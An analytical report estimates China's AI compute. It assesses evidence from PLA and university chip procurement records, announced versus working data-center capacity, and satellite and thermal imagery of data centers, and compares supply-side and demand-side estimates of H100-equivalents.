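WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 named specific AI chips, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers came from every major branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military.

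These numbers are counts of records, and one record may cover a single chip or hundreds. Buyers may also republish tenders that fail. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, had to relist some failed bids in another form, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Tighter export controls could therefore increase the number of records while reducing the number of chips delivered.

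The records only show that some suppliers agreed to deliver chips. WireScreen's title nevertheless presents the records as evidence of acquisition, and its analyst John Costello told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. In one case from The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, a company called Sitonholy won a 780,000-yuan contract in 2022 to supply accelerators to a military cyber unit. It is unclear whether Sitonholy fulfilled the contract, although the US Commerce Department sanctioned it in 2024 for acquiring American products to support the military. Some of the chips very probably arrived, given so many requests over six years, but the records cannot show how many.

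*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* uses 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. If the two datasets define "AI-related" the same way, the PLA published about one award notice for every three requests. The other requests may have failed, or the PLA may not have announced the winners.

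In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including one for 16 H100s in May 2025. They say their data does not allow them to assess the scale of the PLA's use of such chips.

Nvidia objects that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and calls it "silly" to say that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs." In the largest contract WireScreen found, the National University of Defense Technology bought a cluster of 474 linked servers for about $55 million. That is $116,000 per server, little more than a third of the price of Sharetronic's, so the servers probably held fewer or weaker chips. If the chips were Nvidia's, this cluster alone had more than a few dozen, but even with eight in every server it would have had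 fewer than 4,000. The tenders therefore help show whether the military can get restricted chips, but they are not evidence of a hidden project to train a leading model.

Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Its examples include contracts awarded for four A100s and for a "lot" of networking equipment, storage and servers. They also include a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards, but the university had not yet chosen a supplier.

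The true number is probably much higher, because buyers often include restricted chips in large orders that cover many products. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) covers 54 procurement records from Tsinghua University alone over seven months. Some were for the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, so they are not directly comparable with the 56 chips.

### Announced and working capacity

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the American nonprofit SCSP, cites an analyst at a government-affiliated institute who said China had more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024. The report describes these as "built or announced" in one place and as built or under construction in another. Its own count of centers announced before March 2025 is 207, of which only 106 were operating.

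Strider and SCSP found capacity figures for 184 centers, totaling more than 750 exaflops (one exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second). They concluded that China would exceed its target of 105 exaflops of AI compute in 2025, although their total includes both operating and announced centers.

The comparison may also mix units. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives the national target of 300 exaflops, which includes the 105, in 32-bit operations. Strider and SCSP define an exaflop without specifying a precision, and chips are much faster at the lower precisions common in AI. An A100's peak speed is 16 times higher in 16-bit AI calculations than in ordinary 32-bit ones. If the 750 exaflops were all 16-bit figures for A100s, they would equal only about 47 exaflops at 32 bits, and China would miss the target even with every announced center running.

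Official statistics put working capacity much lower. China had 246 exaflops of computing power of all kinds in June 2024, and AI computing made up 22.8% of the total at the end of 2022. Multiplying the two gives 56 exaflops, about a thirteenth of Strider and SCSP's total. The AI share had probably grown by 2024, and the units may differ, so this ratio does not show how much of the announced capacity was never built.

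Many of the chips that operators did install were underused. TMTPost estimated that Chinese AI computing centers made 1.7 billion card-hours available in the first half of 2024, where a card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. Customers used 560 million of them, or about a third. Over the 4,368 hours in that half-year, this is equivalent to having 389,000 chips available continuously and enough work for 128,000. China could still use the idle chips if it needed to, unlike chips that appear only in an approval.

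Some clusters that supposedly had 10,000 chips could not train one large model. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, calls a cluster "fake" if its chips are in several data centers, and "pseudo" if they share a building but work on separate models. In a true cluster, a fast network and scheduling software let all the chips train a single model. Alibaba sells cloud computing and benefits from the idea that other owners use their chips badly, but TMTPost's utilization figures support An's general point. A pseudo cluster might be able to train one large model if its network is good enough and its owner reassigns the chips.

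According to ChinaTalk, many companies and local governments rushed to buy chips because they assumed that owning them would guarantee profits, so waste does not prove that anyone exaggerated. Those who announced plans could also have inflated them to get subsidies, cheap electricity or prestige, but it is unclear how often this happened.

Some local governments have since demanded more from contractors. The tender for a project of about 200 million yuan in Dezhou, Shandong province, required the winner to run the center for at least five years and earn a minimum annual revenue from computing. An award on those terms is better evidence of future use than a contract that covers only construction.

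### Purchases and records that outsiders cannot see

Analysts who rely on public documents can also miss real hardware. Private companies generally do not have to publish tenders, and CSET's military datasets exclude classified documents. Buyers who do publish tenders can conceal what they are getting. WireScreen found that military units often tried to put Nvidia chips in servers from approved Chinese brands to make the order look like a domestic purchase. Some suppliers were shell companies with one employee, and others had switched in a single day from trading food to selling AI chips. Buyers can conceal even more by renting. One military branch signed a 20 million yuan contract for time on chips in a commercial data center, so it had no hardware to import.

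China has also restricted access to the records. In April 2023 the company database Qichacha began requiring a Chinese phone number, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). A rival, Tianyancha, was accessible only from internet addresses in mainland China. According to investingLive, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had also restricted foreign access to procurement documents and patents.

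Research on Chinese chip purchases helped prompt these restrictions. BNN Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* cites the Journal's report that the studies that caught Beijing's attention included a CSET brief, which used thousands of purchasing records to examine the Chinese military's access to American AI chips. Publishing a successful study of tenders can therefore lead to researchers losing access to the records.

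In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tested all 13,508 Chinese government websites in November 2025. About 91% opened from Shanghai, but fewer than half did from any location outside mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Brussee attributes most of the failures to poor connections and found deliberate blocking on roughly 10% of the sites. Parts of Xinjiang's provincial government blocked foreign users. The blocking seems to come from local officials under pressure to improve cybersecurity, which in China includes preventing foreigners from combining public records to deduce secrets.

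The restrictions have not stopped this research, and several of the largest tender studies date from 2026. But the research is now harder for readers to check. Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual requests because the documents were sensitive and no longer online. C4ADS cites its own collection, which it makes available on request. Documents that are restored online may also have changed. According to Brussee, after a 2022 United Nations report on Xinjiang drew on Chinese government websites, the authorities removed several of its sources and later restored them without the sensitive passages.

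A search that finds nothing is now weaker evidence that nothing is there. In the earlier example, finding nothing in the records lowered the probability of a hidden cluster from 10% to about 4.5%. Suppose the analyst could reach only half of the records, so that the search found half as many hidden clusters and wrongly flagged half as many innocent sites. Finding nothing would then lower the probability only to 7.4%.

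## Satellite and thermal imagery of data centers

A building that covers several football fields and the machinery that cools it are harder to hide than a tender, which a government can take offline. Satellite images let analysts check whether a planned data center exists and estimate how much electricity its computers could use. Analysts then use the electricity estimate to estimate the number of chips, which is the least certain result because the roof hides the chips.

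### What is visible at each resolution

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table combines guidance from Epoch AI's *Methodology* and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

| Resolution | Usual source | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 meters | Europe's free Sentinel-2 satellites | Cleared land, new roads, the outlines of large buildings |
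| 50 centimeters | Commercial satellites | Halls, substations, gas turbines, backup generators, the large fans on cooling towers |
| 30 centimeters or finer | The sharpest commercial satellites, and aircraft | The small fans on each chiller |
| 3.5 meters, thermal | Commercial thermal satellites | Warm and cold parts of a site |

From above, data halls and warehouses are both large buildings with flat, pale roofs, but trucks and loading bays around the edges suggest a warehouse. Epoch AI recognizes an AI data center by the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Backup generators are plain boxes without fans, while gas turbines are larger and have round exhaust stacks. American substations are usually open gray yards full of transformers, but those in China and the Gulf states may be indoors. A substation beside a data hall may serve a different customer.

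The two most common kinds of cooling equipment look different. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans on top, and cooling towers have a few fans several meters across.

### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates how much electricity the site can use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team focuses on cooling because they often have little other information about power.

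Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

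IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for the additional heat from power supplies and lights. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's maximum power divided by its IT power. The last two overheads cover the processors, memory and networking that support the AI chips.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, every 3 gallons per minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, so this flow corresponds to 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts, or 211.7 MW.

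Suppose an analyst estimates from the cooling equipment at another site that its total facility power is 300 MW. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, so the IT power would be 250 MW if one of the largest cloud companies runs the site and about 214 MW otherwise.

Estimating the number of chips requires a figure for watts per chip. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry on a data center that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, allows 139 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1,390 watts each with overheads. At that rate, 250 MW could run about 180,000 H100s. The same entry allows 62 MW for 30,000 of the newer B200s, or about 2,070 watts each, so the site could instead run about 121,000 B200s. Each B200 is worth about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), for a total of about 306,000 H100e.

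The table extends the example to two other types of hardware. It uses the ratios of computing power to IT power in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, the second of which covers a Texas site that will probably use Nvidia's Rubin-generation chips.

| Chips on site | IT power per H100e | H100e at 250 MW | H100e at 214 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,390 watts | 180,000 | 154,000 |
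| Google's chips at Omaha | 1,190 watts | 210,000 | 180,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 820 watts | 306,000 | 263,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 455 watts | 550,000 | 471,000 |

The chip generation changes the estimate by a factor of three, compared with 17% for the assumed PUE. Epoch AI narrows the range by estimating which company bought which chips, and assumes that the chips begin operating about three months after they are sold. An analyst studying an undeclared facility would have no such purchase history. The date of the images rules out chips that did not yet exist, but the operator may have installed older ones. The table also omits Huawei's chips, which a hidden site in China might well use.

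Analysts can also make errors before they convert power into chips, because companies do not always say whether the power they report is for IT equipment or the whole facility. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that the developer of the Shackelford site reports 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW for the whole facility. If the 300 MW in the example were IT power, every figure in the 250 MW column would be 20% higher.

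The calculation is more reliable in reverse, for testing a claimed number of chips. The 80,500 Nvidia chips planned for Yiwu, in Xinjiang, would need about 112 MW of IT power. If images showed cooling for only 30 MW, most of those chips could not be running there. Images showing cooling for 112 MW would be much weaker evidence that the chips were running there.

### Estimates checked against disclosures

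According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment. The errors found so far are smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference, such as a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. However, Epoch AI tuned the model on this reference data, so errors could be larger at new sites. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is 214 to 420 MW for an estimate of 300 MW.

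The Federation's report gives Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 as roughly 200 to 500 MW, which it calls consistent with a published capacity of 300 MW. The range is so wide that this agreement is a weak test. 300 MW was also the amount of grid power xAI had requested, and the site had gas turbines as well, so its full capacity may have been higher.

A better figure came out in May 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and gave its size as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Epoch AI had estimated 340 MW of IT power and 230,000 chips. The close match on chips does little to validate the cooling model, because Epoch AI had based its chip count on a breakdown that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, posted online.

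The second Memphis site is a more useful check. In an image from September 2025, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later disclosed in a stock market filing that the first cluster there had about 110,000 processors and 210 MW of "compute power." Epoch AI takes this to mean server power alone and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW. On that reading, the estimate from the chiller count was 16% too low, which is still close enough to be useful.

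Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. An analyst might not notice a mistake that produced a more plausible number.

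Additional sources make such mistakes easier to catch. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building, based on cooling equipment, chips and direct reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

Forecasts from images have been less accurate than measurements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026 and that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio would do so in May. Colossus 2 had 490 MW of IT power in early April and 946 MW by mid-June, so it probably passed 1 GW a few months late. In late November, Prometheus was not among the five largest sites Epoch AI listed, which puts its IT power below 473 MW. Even with a generous 50% overhead, its total facility power would have been below about 710 MW.

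### Announcements checked against images

Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was running. He had claimed a capacity of 1 GW, but Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling there, too little to run the planned 550,000 chips at full power even in winter, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Images are best at testing claims like this, because the missing cooling equipment would have been large and outdoors.

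Gas turbines are also easy to count. In the spring of 2025, aerial photographs of Colossus 1 showed 35 turbines, although xAI had permission for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Campaigners had arranged the flight, but a good satellite image would also have been enough to count the turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

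The number of turbines is more certain than the number that had permits. The Federation says that 15 temporary turbines were permitted in 2024, but the only turbine permit among Epoch AI's sources is from July 2025. If there was no earlier permit, none of the 35 turbines had one when the photographs were taken.

A year later, a similar dispute arose over the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power xAI's data centers. Groups that sued the company in April 2026 believed it had 33, and the state regulator then confirmed 46. The data company Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some turbines may have arrived between the counts.

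In the United Arab Emirates, the Federation compared images of a data center in Ajman with announcements from its builder, Khazna. Khazna's announcement on October 15, 2024 that work had begun was accurate. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter. On April 21, 2025 Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that parts of the foundation were still missing, and in late August the steel frame was still unfinished at the eastern end. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures," but in April it also postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026, after promising operation by the third quarter of 2025.

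SynMax, a company that tracks construction by satellite, has used the same approach on US projects as a group, comparing their progress with permits, public statements and typical building times. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported SynMax's estimate that about 40% of the data centers due that year were likely to be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax also found that builders had not broken ground on 60% of the projects due in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Four companies told the Financial Times that their projects were on schedule.

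One of the disputed projects is the Shackelford site, where the cloud company Oracle will provide OpenAI with computing power from ten buildings. Tom's Hardware reports that the full 1.4 GW is due in late 2026, and that in early April builders had cleared only six plots and begun work on one. Epoch AI's image from April 14 shows more progress, with steel frames on three buildings and roofing on one. By September 4, five buildings had roofs and workers were installing cooling equipment at three, but Epoch AI estimated that no computers were running.

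How late the site is depends on what its developer, Vantage, promised. According to Epoch AI, Vantage's late 2026 target covered only the handover of the first building. A state filing now schedules that handover for February 2027, a few months late. Epoch AI expects the first building to start operating in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028, so the project would be about two years late if the promise was 1.4 GW in 2026.

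According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the research firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays, with as much as 11 GW showing no sign of construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, object that many of these projects were never realistic. For example, one developer announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress there. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast, and report that their own forecast of how much capacity the largest US cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months.

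The two sides disagree about whether a project that was never likely to open on time counts as delayed. This makes little difference to an estimate of compute, since a site without construction has no working chips.

Knuhtsen and colleagues get more precise results by counting chillers. The developer of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. The first building went up very quickly, and in September an executive said its full 50 MW would be ready imminently. An image from December 15 shows half the building's chillers still not in place, so only about 25 MW could have been running.

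### Signs that a site is running

Installed equipment may be idle, and ordinary images show only a few signs that it is running. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves colored traces. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats such traces on many fans, along with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are in use, though the cars alone would show only that staff were there.

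Thermal images are more direct evidence because they record the heat a site gives off. In Vineland, a 50 MW unit had a reported start date of October 2025 and a roof full of cooling equipment. A thermal drone survey found the equipment uniformly cold, and SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concludes that the unit was not yet running. An ordinary image would have shown the finished cooling system but not that it was cold.

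Drones have to get near the site, which is rarely possible at a secret one. Satellites avoid this problem, but their images are less sharp. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite with a thermal resolution of 3.5 meters, in March 2026. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that such images can reveal when a data center starts up and whether all or only one section of it is running. The company is advertising to investors and has not published a comparison of its start dates with operators' records. The claim is plausible for a large campus, since a row of working chillers covers many pixels.

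A data center's power use is hard to calculate from thermal images because a thermal camera records surface temperature, which depends on sun, wind and the type of cooling as well as power use. Much of the waste heat also leaves as warm air or water vapor. Comparing a site with its own earlier images is more reliable than calculating its power use from a single image.

The heat from a data center reveals almost nothing about the computing that produced it. SatVu's vice president Thomas Cobti told the space news outlet Payload that thermal images show "sort of what is happening underneath the structure." One of the company's best-known images is of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the town's largest mine uses 700 MW, which is as much as a leading AI data center. The mine's specialized chips cannot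 train an AI model, but they turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do.

Images also may not show when a data center changes users. When Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, Epoch AI saw no major change at the site between February and mid-June 2026, apart from some new solar panels nearby. An outsider who relied on images would still have credited the compute to xAI.

### The objection of Heim and Pilz

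In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because they do not readily reveal the number, type or power consumption of chips. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that images cannot show chips or other indoor equipment, but replies that they can still independently confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity. It also suggests that images of an unfinished hall could reveal where rows of servers will stand, but gives no example of a successful count.

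Heim and Pilz are right about the chips, since the images alone could not distinguish 180,000 H100e from 550,000 in the 300 MW example. Their point about power is weaker now that Epoch AI has published its cooling model. However, the model estimates the maximum power a site can use, and Epoch AI says that average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. The model is most useful where a rough upper limit is enough, as it was for Musk's claim of 1 GW.

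Even an upper limit can be estimated only if the cooling equipment is visible. Data centers built to the standard design of Amazon's cloud business have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI's model does not cover these buildings, but Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

### Known and unknown sites

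All of these checks began with sites whose locations were already known. The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding undiscovered data centers, because the halls look too much like other industrial buildings. Its method is meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, then uses images to find the exact location. After The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, the team searched Madison County and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana. Researchers sometimes find a site by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

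A search without such clues would be expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Xinjiang covers about 1.66 million square kilometers, so photographing all of it once would cost at least $25 million. At the lowest price, images of a few square kilometers around a known address would cost under $100. Searchers could first look for large construction sites in the free Sentinel-2 images and buy sharper images only of those sites. They would still have to tell data centers apart from factories and warehouses, and they would miss an operator that moved into an existing building.

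Epoch AI estimates that its catalog covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The figure was about 15% when Epoch launched the catalog in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By late November 2026, the catalog had 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW.

Epoch AI's catalog mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritizes large ones, so many ordinary sites are absent and the missing compute is not necessarily hidden. Coverage is also uneven between countries. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that when the catalog had 86 sites, only three were in China, and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources rather than a lack of Chinese data centers.

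## Estimates of China's total AI compute

Each kind of trace covers only part of a country's hardware. Company accounts cover legal sales, for example, and court cases cover some of the smuggling. In April 2026 two analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the total compute available to Chinese developers. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips from every source, and Nick Corvino worked backward from the computing that Chinese users and developers do. Both got about 2.8 million H100e.

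### The count by source

| Source of chips | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. Analysts are most confident about the chips that Nvidia designed for China. They are less certain of China's share of A100 sales because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide.

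Zakaria considers the figure for Chinese manufacturers fairly reliable too, because it draws on company reports. But Huawei accounts for about 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e and does not publish its Ascend production. The rest comes from nine smaller designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head with an estimated 470,000 chips, equivalent to only 70,500 H100e. The figures for some of these companies end in mid-2025.

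The other two rows are much closer to guesses, and together they make up 52% of the total. For remote access, Zakaria estimated a range for each known project, then allowed for unreported ones. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle.

The interval for the total is almost exactly the sum of the four lower ends (1.75 million) to the sum of the four upper ends (4.8 million). Adding the ends is appropriate only if all four errors are in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the interval would shrink to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The published interval is therefore conservative, unless Zakaria made the ranges for smuggling and remote access too narrow.

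### The estimate from demand

Corvino first estimated how much compute China needs for inference, which ChinaTalk puts at 237,000 H100e running continuously for chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses. The largest item is 50,000 H100e for businesses that connect their own software to a model. Corvino based it on OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organizations each used over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a year and about 9,000 used over 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens a year, which would occupy about 41,000 H100e at an assumed 800,000 tokens per H100e per hour. Corvino added a rough allowance for OpenAI's American rivals, then assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones.

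For training, Corvino started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised it by half in case the company had understated it. Corvino then scaled this up to 20 companies and state bodies and added other kinds of models, which gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilization, each provides 2,336 hours, so training requires about 128,000 H100e.

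The remaining steps allow for idle chips:

chips for inference = 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000

minimum fleet = 431,000 + 128,000 = about 558,000

whole fleet = 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

The 55% allows for quiet hours and spare capacity. The 20% is the share of all chips China has ever bought that is "doing anything at a given moment." The rest may be in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. Corvino took the 20% from conversations and other people's estimates, and the result depends heavily on it. China would have 5.6 million H100e if 10% of the chips were working, and 1.9 million if 30% were.

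The last step also appears to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes them. If 20% of the fleet is working at any moment, the fleet size is the number of working chips divided by 20%. There are 271,000 working chips, with 237,000 for inference and an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). This gives a fleet of about 1.4 million, half the published estimate of 2.8 million. Reaching 2.8 million would require assuming that slightly less than 10% of the fleet is working.

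Official usage data suggests much higher demand. China used 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the head of the National Data Administration (Fujian government, 2026). At Corvino's rate, 100 trillion tokens a day would require 5.2 million H100e, or 22 times the estimate for all inference. That rate is probably far too low for these tokens, since many may come from small models or from prompts, and chips process prompts much faster than they generate output. But if chips process tokens faster than Corvino assumed, the estimate of 50,000 H100e for businesses is too high.

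### What the agreement proves

The match between the two totals is weak evidence for either. Corvino's range of 1.9 to 5.6 million covers nearly all of Zakaria's interval, so some overlap was almost certain. The central figures match only because Corvino chose 20%; with 25%, the demand estimate would have been 2.2 million.

The two totals also cover different chips. Corvino's last step gives the number of chips China has bought, while Zakaria's total includes a million H100e that Chinese firms only rent. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's total is 1.8 million. That is still fairly close to the demand estimate if idle chips are counted once, which is 1.4 million with a range of 0.9 to 2.7 million. The comparison is more useful for ruling out extremes, such as a total of 10 million H100e, of which Corvino's workloads would keep less than 3% busy.

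Two estimates can also have similar totals but differ on the number of each type of chip. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China add up to about 4.8 million before conversion to H100e. But CSIS left out smuggled chips and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. For the types of chip that CSIS included, ChinaTalk's figures add up to only 3.0 million. The largest difference is in Huawei's Ascends, which CSIS put at 1.9 million and ChinaTalk at 1.25 million. CSIS also estimated 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times ChinaTalk's 237,500.

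Some estimates agree because they share inputs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million of roughly 20 million H100e, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Zakaria's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, but both figures come from Epoch AI. If Epoch AI had overestimated Huawei's output by 30%, Zakaria's total would be about 160,000 H100e too high, and comparing the two estimates would not reveal the mistake.

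A standard formula shows how little such estimates add to one another. For *n* equally reliable estimates whose errors have a correlation of *r*:

error of the average = error of one estimate × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

Suppose three estimates are each typically off by a factor of two. If their errors are independent, their geometric average is typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by a factor of 1.9, so it is hardly better than a single estimate.

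### Compute rented abroad

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese firms could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The range is wide because the lower figure includes only rentals that have come to light, while the upper figure includes all the compute available to rent. To calculate the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left about 16 million, and subtracting what leading American laboratories use left 11 million. After examining the smaller buyers, King concluded that about 9 million were available to rent. Chinese firms could have all of them only if nobody else rented any.

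Chinese firms would reach the lower figure by renting 7% of the available chips, and ChinaTalk's 1,026,000 by renting 11%. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower end. That seems reasonable because other customers also rent these chips, but unreported deals would push the number up. King also cites ChinaTalk's estimate as similar, but both estimates rely on published reports of Chinese rentals, so they would miss the same secret deals.

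Individual deals are easier to establish than the total. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips amount to about 37,500 H100e, or 6% of King's lower figure. They are also about 49 times the threshold in the American licensing rule of November 2026, so US officials could soon get a much better count from license applications.

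Zakaria doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader commented that this delay should not prevent training, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, since most traffic during training is between chips in the same data center. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centers in Southeast Asia to train their latest models.

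Rented chips are easy to confuse with smuggled ones. Using Epoch AI's newer median of 660,000 H100e for smuggling would raise ChinaTalk's total to about 3.05 million. But Epoch AI's estimate allows for some of the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites. If those chips stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers, they would belong under remote access rather than smuggling, and the new total might include them twice.

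### Official figures and their units

The Chinese government publishes its own total. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590 exaflops in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). Converting this to H100e requires knowing the precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and its 16-bit peak is half that:

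if the total is 16-bit: 1,590 × 10<sup>18</sup> ÷ (989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 1.6 million H100e

if the total is 8-bit: 1,590 × 10<sup>18</sup> ÷ (1,979 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 0.8 million H100e

The official total is for 16-bit computing, since 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, reports the same number from the National Data Administration and labels it FP16, a 16-bit format. The total is therefore about 12% below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. It supports ChinaTalk's figure better than the estimate from demand does, because the government presumably gets its data from Chinese operators and not from Epoch AI or CNAS. However, the announcements do not explain how officials count or whether operators report chips they obtained illegally.

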